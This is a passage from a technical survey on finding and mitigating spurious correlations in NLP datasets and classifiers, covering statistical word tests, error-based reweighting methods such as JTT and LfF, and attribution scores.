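With no bias (r = 0), this probability is 1/2. If the collector discards half of the negative reviews that contain the word (r = 1/2), it is 2/3, and it approaches 1 as r does. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what biased collection produces, not that people collect data this way.

In a dataset with n examples of the word, the observed share varies around p with variance

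p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n).

More data from the same process reduces the variance of the observed share but does not change p. At r = 0.5, the observed share has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.47 points with 10,000, but its mean is 2/3 instead of 1/2 in both cases. A larger dataset is therefore just as biased, but statistical tests can detect more of the bias.

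The test compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that the competency assumption predicts:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

In a three-label dataset, where p₀ = 1/3, 40% of the examples containing a certain word might be contradictions. If the word appears in 90 examples, z is about 1.3, which chance could easily produce. If it appears in 3,600, z is 8.5. The unsmoothed PMI is 0.18 in both cases.

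Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI. They used a 1% significance level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. This puts the threshold for z near 5. The word in the example would need about 1,250 examples to cross it. A word that occurs only in contradictions would need about 14, and a word with a share of 34%, barely above a third, would need about 125,000. A high z is thus strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be weak.

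The test flagged many more words than a ranking by PMI would suggest. "For" and "to" had the highest values for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment". These common words have modest deviations and fit the habits Gururangan and colleagues had described, such as adding a purpose ("to catch a stick") to make a hypothesis neutral.

To see whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occur at least 20 times. They gave the model each word on its own, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, with the other sentence left empty. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral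 and 12.5 for contradiction. So the model had learned some of these correlations. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

The test can also handle unbalanced labels. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) set p₀ to each label's share of the data in *CKBP v2*, a collection of common-sense statements of which experts judged about 22% plausible. The test then checks whether a word changes the probability of a label, rather than whether all labels are equally likely given the word.

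### The case of "amazing"

Suppose that half of the film reviews in a dataset are positive, but 80% of those containing "amazing" are positive. Then z exceeds 5 once about 70 reviews contain the word, so the test will flag it in any large collection. Yet most people would call "amazing" a genuine feature.

The example is from Gardner and colleagues, who argue that a competent reader knows "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review, and is little evidence of whether a machine understands language. They accept that using it would help a system meant only to sort film reviews accurately. Whether "amazing" is a false alarm therefore depends on whether the classifier is meant to understand language or only to sort reviews, which the z-test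 cannot determine.

The z-test's result is coarse even for someone who wants a test of understanding. Eisenstein's objection that informative words differ in whether they affect the correct label applies here too. If most reviews of pizza are positive, the test flags "pizza" just as it flags "amazing". Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, note that researchers use "spurious" for correlations that exist for no good reason, for correlations that fail in new contexts, and for every correlation between a single word and a label. The z-test detects correlations in the last and broadest sense, and many of them are not spurious in the narrower ones.

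### Why balancing the data does not solve the problem

If every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, the obvious remedy is to add or remove examples until each word is equally common under every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this removes either too little or too much. Their first example is a tiny training set for sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
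| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the set satisfies the competency assumption. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases without learning what "not" does. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, then triples, and so on.

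However, balancing pairs can make the task impossible to learn. For example, if a label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, neither input predicts it alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding a copy of every example with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, balancing all combinations of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

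They also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. Readers fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would learn to make none. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which there is reason to suppress even when they predict the label. They grant that partial balancing often improves generalisation, and argue only against treating balancing as a complete cure.

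Gururangan and colleagues noticed a more practical drawback of removing examples. Deleting all contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so its absence becomes a cue for contradiction.

Small edits by people can work better, but only if the right share of them change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues proved that the practical way to remove a bias is to have about half of the edits change the label, though the proof relies on strong independence assumptions that they say real edits cannot meet. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median rate of label changes across words was 43%, and almost all words in the edited questions passed the z-test. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many deviations as the originals. If 80% of reviews with a certain word are positive, and editors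 reverse every label but leave the word in place, 20% of the edited reviews with that word will be positive, so the correlation changes direction but remains as strong as before.

### Searching for patterns with a learned grammar

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) learn a grammar from the dataset to search for patterns that cannot be found by counting words, such as "the hypothesis replaces the subject of the premise with its opposite".

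The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, that expand abstract symbols into other symbols or words. Applying rules until only words remain produces a tree, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Several trees can produce the same sentence, so the sentence's probability is the sum of their probabilities. For sentence pairs, a single tree produces both sentences. Its leaves are pairs such as "man/woman", for a word that changes between the premise and the hypothesis, or "∅/tall", for a word that appears only in the hypothesis.

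The method has three steps.

1. Friedman and colleagues fix the number of symbols at 96 and adjust the rule probabilities by gradient descent, so that the training sentences become as probable as possible. They withhold the labels, so that a symbol means the same thing whatever the label is.
2. They find the most probable tree for every training example and collect all its complete subtrees, meaning those that end in words. Each distinct subtree becomes a candidate feature that an example either has or lacks.
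3. They rank these features by their mutual information with the label and group the best ones by the symbol at the top of the subtree.

Mutual information is

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) · log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ],

where Y is the label, Z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. It averages the PMI over every case, including those in which the feature is absent. A feature that occurs in one example out of 10,000 therefore gets a very low score even if it predicts the label perfectly, which avoids PMI's bias towards rare words.

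In Friedman and colleagues' grammar for IMDb, one symbol covered ratings. Reviews with phrases like "4/10" were negative 96.8% of the time, and reviews with phrases like "10/10" were positive 98.8% of the time. Another symbol covered lengths of time such as "90 minutes", and 76.7% of reviews containing phrases from its negative group were negative. A reviewer's own score is a good reason for the label unless the task is to judge sentiment from the prose alone, though Friedman and colleagues call the ratings a shortcut. Mentions of running time are a clearer example of a spurious feature.

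They also tested BERT on SNLI and QQP examples where the pattern pointed to the wrong label. QQP is a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. In the table, "usual label" means the most common label among training examples with the pattern.

| Pattern | Training examples | Usual label | BERT accuracy, usual label | BERT accuracy, other labels |
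|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| SNLI: subject reversed ("man/woman") | 1,235 | Contradiction (91.1%) | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| SNLI: verb reversed ("standing/sitting") | 695 | Contradiction (92.6%) | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| SNLI: adjective added ("∅/tall") | 1,945 | Neutral (72.1%) | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| SNLI: verb copied ("running/running") | 1,326 | Entailment (68.4%) | 98.6% | 83.6% |
| QQP: shared popular topic ("world war") | 2,179 | Same meaning (82.9%) | 98.4% | 56.9% |
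| QQP: word dropped ("like/∅") | 21,299 | Different meaning (61.6%) | 85.4% | 86.8% |

The gap is large for the patterns that best predict the label and absent for the dropped word, which is a weak predictor. The lowest figures are imprecise, though. Judging from the training counts, the validation data probably contain only about 13 pairs with a reversed verb and another label, so the 55.6% would have a standard error of about 14 points.

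Friedman and colleagues then used the grammar to build larger tests. They edited validation examples to insert a pattern where the correct label should differ from the one that usually goes with it, for instance by describing a ball in the hypothesis as "white" when the premise mentions black dogs. Edits of this kind misled BERT in 71.1% of 281 cases, and adding an adjective such as "sad" to the subject of a contradiction misled it in 45.6% of 1,470 cases. A case counted as a failure if any one of several edits misled BERT, so these rates are higher than the error rate for a single edit.

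Friedman and colleagues also tried to repair the model by training a simple classifier on the grammar's rules, then retraining BERT with more weight on the examples that this classifier got wrong. The failure rate for added adjectives fell from 45.6% to 29.4%, but for reversed adjectives it fell only from 71.1% to 68.7%, well within the variation between training runs. They suggest that the training data have too few counter-examples to the second pattern, in which case reweighting has few examples to emphasize.

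The time needed to analyse a pair with the grammar grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so Friedman and colleagues left out about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP. One tree must also fit both sentences, which suits SNLI's short captions but not pairs with very different structures. Like word counts, the grammar misses cues that its features cannot express, such as the overall tone of a text.

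### Evidence about the data, not the model

None of these counts shows which correlations a particular model uses. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first part of SNLI and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, but the split cannot rule out another explanation. A hypothesis like "Nobody is outside" may also contradict its premise so plainly that a model which compares the two sentences properly can classify it easily.

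Ravuru and Srivastava found ten word-based features in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, that correlate strongly with sentiment, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 features occurred often enough to test with counterfactual edits, and BERT's predictions did not change significantly for any of them. A detector that relied on the correlations alone would have wrongly flagged all thirteen, because BERT evidently did not depend on those words when others expressed the same opinion.

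Word statistics can also miss the most important spurious features. In CivilComments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while Ravuru and Srivastava's language model proposed candidates that included six of the eight identities the dataset tracks.

Recent work therefore treats a corpus test as a first step. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to find training examples that should get less weight. That model was most confident about contradictions, and its main cues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats it as an open question whether models that see both sentences use such cues at all, and credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing to settle it by editing the inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution*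 (2026) edits the inputs of language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of that work and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

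## Inferring hidden groups from a model's mistakes

Corpus statistics do not show which cues a trained model uses, but the model's mistakes give some evidence. A classifier that labels MNLI pairs by looking for negation mislabels entailed or neutral hypotheses that contain a word like "never" and contradictions that contain no such word. Collecting its errors therefore yields examples from the groups where the cue misleads, even when the cue is unknown.

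A fully trained network is a poor source of such errors because it may have memorised its training data. Several methods therefore begin with a smaller or less trained model and assume it has learned only the easiest cues.

### Evidence that easy cues come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this assumption on images in which each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit in these images scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97% compared with 100%). So the spurious feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the genuine one. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on images with unusual colours rose at first,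 and began to fall only when the loss on the other images was close to zero.

BERT behaves similarly with a planted shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added a code for a label, such as "0" for contradiction, to 30% of MNLI's training hypotheses. The code was correct in 60% to 90% of those hypotheses. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test pairs with the correct code and almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one. But a one-character code is much easier to learn than most natural cues, so the tendency to learn shortcuts first may be less clear in real data.

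### Just Train Twice

The simplest method is that of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, usually called JTT. It has four steps.

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
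4. Train a second model on the new set in the standard way.

If the first model misclassifies 20% of the examples and λ is 6, the errors make up 60% of the new training set. A second model that relied on the same cue would have a high loss on this set.

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which groups made up the MNLI error set. The middle column below gives each group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data.

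| Group | Over-representation among errors | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral, negation word | 2.2 | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 1.35 | 77.0% |
| Entailment, negation word | 1.14 | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation word | 1.07 | 81.8% |
| Entailment, no negation word | 0.73 | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, negation word | 0.19 | 94.5% |

The order is what we would expect from a model that uses negation, but the signal is weak. Neutral pairs with a negation word make up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set. Because the error set includes 67.1% of these pairs, it must contain about 30% of all training examples. The clearest sign of the shortcut is that the error set contains almost no contradictions with negation words. The signal is stronger on CivilComments, where the worst group makes up 0.9% of the data and 7.8% of the error set.

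Such an imprecise set can still help in training. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the bird's habitat, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so apparently the mix of groups matters more than the specific examples. But the shortcut alone does not explain that mix. Waterbirds on water were over-represented in the error set by a factor of 2.4, although their background points to the correct label, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, so part of JTT's benefit seems to come from rebalancing the labels.

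### Graded weights instead of a list of errors

LfF, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains both models at the same time and gives each example a continuous weight. Let p be the probability that the first model assigns to the correct label. The first model's loss is (1 − p<sup>q</sup>)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and its gradient is the usual one multiplied by p<sup>q</sup>. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. This shifts the first model's training toward examples it already gets right, which reinforces the patterns it learned early.

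The second model weights each example by

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two models' ordinary losses on it. Suppose the second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the first model gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.77, and if the first model gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.07.

Methods designed for language make the first model weak in other ways. Utama and colleagues train a copy of the main model on a small random sample, then apply it to the rest of the training data. They train for several epochs because a model that sees each example only once makes low-confidence predictions, which makes biased examples harder to identify. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) instead trains TinyBERT, a network with 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

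Both groups then use a product of experts, which adds the weak model's output scores to the main model's during training. The weak model stays fixed and is dropped after training. With two labels, let w and m be the scores by which the weak and main models favour the correct label. The size of the update to m is 1 − σ(m + w), where σ is the logistic function. If the main model is undecided (m = 0), the update is 0.05 when the weak model is confidently right (w = 3), 0.5 when it is undecided (w = 0) and 0.95 when it is confidently wrong (w = −3). The main model therefore learns most from examples that the weak model gets confidently wrong.

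In Utama and colleagues' experiments, this raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, where shared words often point to the wrong answer, from 61.5% to 68.5%, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. A product of experts with a weak model designed by hand around the known cue had reached 67.9% on HANS. In Sanh and colleagues' version, HANS accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs without entailment but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs with entailment.

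### Sorting examples into environments or clusters

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to divide the data into two environments. This is EIIL, which did well on one version of the coloured digits and failed on the other in Lin and colleagues' tests. It starts from a fixed reference model Φ, usually the result of standard training, and gives each training example i a probability q<sub>i</sub>(e) of belonging to environment e. The loss in that environment is

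R<sup>e</sup>(q) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>(e) · ℓ(w · Φ(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>),

where N is the number of examples and w is a multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. EIIL then searches for the assignment q that maximises

‖∇<sub>w</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(q)‖.

This gradient measures how fast the loss would change if the model became more or less confident. If the model relies on negation, higher confidence lowers the loss where negation points to the correct label and raises it elsewhere. Putting these two kinds of examples in separate environments makes the gradient large in both. The last step is to train a new model on the inferred environments with either IRM or group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the worst group's loss.

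Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes an ideal case in which the label y and a spurious feature z each take two values and the reference model uses only z. The two environments that violate invariance most strongly are then the examples with y = z, which the model classifies correctly, and those with y ≠ z, which it gets wrong. Within each environment z determines the label completely, but in opposite ways, so the expected label for a given z differs as much as it can between the two. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation that produced exactly this split between correct predictions and errors, so EIIL used the same kind of information there as JTT.

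Clustering can find groups that a division into right and wrong predictions would merge. GEORGE, the method introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), trains a standard model and compresses the activations of its second-to-last layer to fewer dimensions. It then clusters the examples of each label separately and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. The argument is that a model's predictions depend only on its activations. If two subgroups had identical distributions of activations, the model would do equally well on both, so a large gap in accuracy implies that the activations differ.

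Hidden groups may not differ enough to produce clean clusters. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, men are 6% of the blond people, and a classifier with standard training was 40.3% accurate on them. The best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the activations of a separate, extensively pre-trained image network, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On their other datasets, which also consisted of images, the original activations worked better.

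### Worst-group accuracy and the labelled validation set

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on text in 2021:

| Training method | Group labels for training | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | No | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| LfF | No | 70.2% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| JTT | No | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
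| Group DRO | Yes | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

JTT closed about half of the gap between standard training and group DRO on MNLI, and nearly all of it on CivilComments. But simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, which makes JTT's result there less impressive. Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on CivilComments, using a smaller BERT-style model. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for standard training, 67.0% for EIIL and 69.8% for group DRO.

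All of these figures depend on a validation set with group labels, which the researchers used to choose settings such as T and λ. Liu and colleagues measured what happens without one by choosing the settings for average accuracy on their two image datasets:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
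| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels, both methods scored lower than standard training with settings chosen for the worst group, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The labelled set can be small (119 photographs were enough for JTT on Waterbirds), but someone has to know which shortcut feature to label before the search begins.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues found the same problem on text in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). They chose all settings by accuracy on the worst label, with no information about groups. JTT's worst-group accuracy was then 65.1% on MNLI and 51.0% on CivilComments, below the 66.4% and 63.2% of standard training. Their own method, MARLA, reached 69.7% and 71.6%. JTT did beat standard training on CivilComments when validation labels were available for a single identity,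 such as "Muslim", scoring about 58% compared with 48.0%.

JTT also did worse than standard training when Ravuru and Srivastava trained models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI. For BERT, overall accuracy was 75.4% with JTT and 80.1% with standard training. For RoBERTa, it was 81.9% with JTT and 84.3% with standard training. They left JTT out on CivilComments because standard training made too few errors there.

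Two of the older methods do not need group labels for tuning. GEORGE uses accuracy on the worst cluster to choose settings, and Utama and colleagues used HANS only for the final evaluation. However, worst-cluster accuracy is an optimistic estimate of accuracy on the true worst group. For standard training on CelebA, worst-cluster accuracy was 56.7% and true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%. The estimate was still much closer than the average accuracy of 95.7%.

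### Mistakes that have other causes

A model can misclassify an example because the label is wrong. Networks tend to learn randomly labelled examples late, as they do examples that contradict an easy cue. Even at a low rate of label noise, mislabelled examples can outnumber a small group. JTT's error set contained about two thirds of MNLI's worst group, or 0.67% of the training data. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the first model's predictions differed from nearly all of them, the error set would contain more than four mislabelled examples for each one from the worst group. JTT would then copy each of those mislabelled examples λ times. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels can mislead their method too.

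Correctly labelled examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups on which a model performs poorly because they are rare from groups that are inherently hard to tell apart from another class. Reweighting can help with the rare groups, but no method can reduce error below the task's inherent limit.

The opposite problem is having too few errors. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT fitted its MNLI training data nearly perfectly, so its set of training errors would be almost empty. JTT avoids this by stopping training early. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for errors only in held-out data for the same reason. Neither remedy works if the cue predicts the label almost perfectly. When Sanh and colleagues inserted a code that indicated the label, the product of experts lost accuracy as the code's reliability approached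 100%, because the code was wrong in hardly any examples.

The first model may also rely on the genuine feature. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in the coloured digits, which changes whether shape or colour is the better predictor. With more than 20% noise, standard training produced a model that relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With less than 10%, the standard model relied on shape and did well by itself, while EIIL failed because it treated shape as spurious. EIIL did well at every noise level when given a reference model that used only colour. For natural text, building such a model requires already knowing the shortcut, and Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that the pooled data cannot show whether the feature the first model relies on is spurious.

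Finally, a weak model usually learns several shortcuts at once. Sanh and colleagues read 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had misclassified with high confidence. It had labeled 460 of them as contradictions, and 430 of these had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had labeled 510 as entailments, and in 430 of these the two sentences shared at least five words. The error set therefore mixed mistakes from two shortcuts, negation and word overlap, and perhaps from others, since words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to go with wrong predictions of contradiction.

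Utama and colleagues point out that a model that captures several biases downweights more examples, which leaves less data to learn from. On the Quora question pairs, their product of experts lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for true duplicates from 87.9 to 77.4. They reduced this drop to about 7 points by gradually restoring the weight of the suspect examples during training.

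### From a set of examples to a name

All these methods output a set of examples, or a weight for each example, without naming a feature. Sanh and colleagues could count negation words because they knew from earlier research to look for negation.

Their counts suggest a simple first step: splitting the errors by predicted label. Negation words occur in 93% of the pairs wrongly labeled as contradictions, but in only about 20% of all MNLI hypotheses, based on the longer word list in the counts rebuilt earlier. Among the pairs wrongly labeled as entailments, 84% have high word overlap, but that figure is harder to judge without knowing how many of the other pairs share five words.

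Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues automate this kind of comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023). They search for a small set of word patterns that distinguish correct predictions from errors, and prefer the set that gives the shortest combined description of the patterns and the data. In tests where the true patterns were known, the method recovered them, even with large vocabularies and few errors. It can only identify cues that consist of particular words.

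Language models can describe broader cues. *SEAL* (2022) clusters a model's errors, divides the clusters until each has fewer than 25 examples, and prompts a language model such as GPT-3 to describe what the examples have in common. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models in a loop to make each description more precise. In its human evaluation, people were over 25% better, in relative terms, at interpreting a classifier's systematic errors when given these descriptions than when given examples from each cluster.

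That result is evidence that the descriptions are useful to readers. It does not show that the classifier uses the feature, because a description such as "reviews that mention a sequel" may fit a group of errors that have some other cause. A search through many possible descriptions will also find some that fit by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), an audit of language models, reports an automatic search that returned a subgroup with a 95% error rate, defined by three conditions at once. The paper treats such subgroups as candidates and warns that a long combination is no evidence that each condition in it explains the errors.

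### From a set of examples to a direction

Steering needs a direction in activation space, and the most obvious one is a difference of means:

d = (mean activation of the errors) − (mean activation of the correct predictions).

The experiments with JTT, LfF, EIIL and GEORGE did not test this step, and it may work poorly. In JTT's error set for MNLI, the share of neutral pairs with negation words is only 1.2 points higher than in the training data, so these pairs would contribute little to d. Comparing neutral pairs that the model misclassifies as contradictions with neutral pairs that it labels correctly would make negation more prominent, but the two sets also differ in predicted label by construction. The resulting direction would probably include the model's general representation of contradiction, and suppressing it could also damage correct predictions.

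The closest tested method is MARLA, by Gourabathina and colleagues. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is again the probability of the correct label and γ sets how strongly errors count. It then computes the weighted covariance of the activations and keeps the k directions with the most variance. Finally, it learns a correction to the output scores that depends only on the activation's components along those directions.

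In an artificial task with K hidden minority groups, each with its own direction, the weighted covariance dropped sharply after exactly K directions. Worst-group accuracy recovered once the correction used K directions. Directions from the unweighted covariance did not help, however many were used. On MNLI and CivilComments, restricting the correction to directions from the weighted covariance gave better worst-group accuracy than retraining the whole output layer.

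So a classifier's errors can reveal directions that are useful for correcting it, at least when the failures lie in a few dimensions. But any one direction may not represent a particular shortcut, because directions of high variance among the errors can mix several cues with label noise. To name a direction, *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) scores texts by how closely their embeddings align with it, then shows a language model a sample of texts with their scores and asks for descriptions that might explain the scores. These descriptions are still only candidate features.

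## Attribution methods that name suspicious words

Attribution methods score individual words, and a detector can collect the words that score high across many texts. A classifier's errors show which groups of examples it gets wrong, but not which feature they share.

### Four ways to score a word

A network first turns each word t into an embedding e(t), a vector of numbers. Let p be the probability of the label the model predicts. Four common scores are:

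- **Gradient:** the length of ∇<sub>e(t)</sub> p, which measures how fast p changes when the embedding changes slightly.
- **Gradient times input:** ∇<sub>e(t)</sub> p · e(t). This score has a sign, so a word can count for or against the prediction.
- **Integrated gradients:** e(t) · (1/m) Σ<sub>k=1…m</sub> ∇<sub>e(t)</sub> p(k/m · e). This scales all the embeddings up from zero in m steps and averages the gradient along the way.
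- **LIME:** delete random words many times, record p for each shortened copy, and fit a linear model that predicts p from the words that remain. Its coefficients are the scores.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses gradient times input with the loss in place of p, which only multiplies all the scores in a text by the same factor. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) applies the integrated-gradients sum to a network's neurons instead of the input words.

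Take the text "Spielberg's dull film" and a toy classifier that adds 3 for "Spielberg", subtracts 1 for "dull" and ignores "film". The total is 2, and the logistic function turns it into an 88% probability of "positive". If each word's embedding is the single number 1, the scores are:

| Method | Spielberg | dull | film |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0 |
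| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | −0.19 | 0 |
| LIME (all deletions, equal weights) | 0.53 | −0.15 | 0 |

The plain gradients are small because p is already close to its maximum and changes little. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, and its scores add up to 0.38, the difference between 88% and the 50% that the model gives an empty text. All four methods rank "Spielberg" first, which is correct for this model, but none shows that "Spielberg" is spurious and "dull" is genuine.

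### Comparing corpora and swapping synonyms

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) try to make that distinction automatically in three steps.

1. **Extract influential words.** BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text, and its output layer reads only the marker's final vector. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to that vector. Wang and colleagues average these weights over the last layer's attention heads, multiply them by the predicted probability, and reverse the sign if the prediction is negative. They average the result for each word over the corpus, normalise it and take the logarithm. Finally, they subtract λ/log(1 + c), where c is the word's count, to penalise rare words.
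2. **Compare corpora.** They run the same model on a second corpus, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract one from the other. If "Spielberg" scored 0.9 on film reviews and 0.2 on restaurant reviews, the difference of 0.7 would make it a suspect. "Great", with 0.95 and 0.90, would not be one.
3. **Swap synonyms.** They replace each suspect with similar words from word vectors and two knowledge bases, WordNet and DBpedia, and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. If it hardly changes, they treat the word as genuine and drop it. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Lee" turned one positive prediction negative, so "Spielberg" stays on the list.

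To mitigate the shortcuts, they mask the listed words in the training data, the test data or both.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues use attention for the score in step 1. They use integrated gradients only in a side comparison, where the choice made little difference: 32% of the top 50 words for SST-2 were shortcuts with attention and 34% with integrated gradients. They also warn that attention can mislead people about how a model decides. Later papers can give the wrong impression of the score. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, describe it as "model attributions" and cite the paper that introduced integrated gradients.

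The score is also undefined for words whose average has the opposite sign to the total, because a logarithm needs a positive number. The influential words that the paper lists for SST-2, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt", are all positive words. The ranking also depends on λ more than the paper suggests, since the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%.

### How many of the flagged words were shortcuts

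Wang and colleagues judged the lists by showing each word in sample sentences to three crowd workers and asking, "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". A "no" meant that the word was a shortcut. The table gives the share of shortcuts among the 50 top-ranked words after each step.

| Dataset | Influential words | After comparing corpora | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
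| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mainly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On SST-2, comparing corpora hardly helped, and two thirds of the words on the final list were still false alarms. The kitchen list was good from the start because it contained many product words, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils".

The crowd workers judged only whether a word was a good reason for the label, not whether the model used it. A random list of words like "the" and "of" would have scored close to 100%. Evidence that the model used a word has to come from the attention scores and the synonym test, and the synonym test is imperfect. In one example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" produced "keep loaf I made fresh", and the prediction changed from negative to positive, possibly because of the odd grammar.

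One experiment also measured how many known shortcut words the method missed. The researchers used biographies of surgeons and physicians, with few female surgeons and few male physicians, so that a model would learn to rely on gender. The known shortcut consisted of twelve words, such as "she" and "mr". The method's top ten words included six of them, and its top 50 included nine, still missing three.

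The gains in robustness were small. Masking shortcut words in both training and test data changed accuracy on other kinds of reviews by between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points. Masking them in the biographies' training data reduced the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy fell for both groups, from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and from 94.0% to 93.3% for men. Wang and colleagues masked only words that people had confirmed as shortcuts, so these results do not show what masking the automatic list would achieve.

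### When both corpora share the cue

Step 2 relies on the assumption that spurious words matter in one corpus and not in another, which can fail in both directions.

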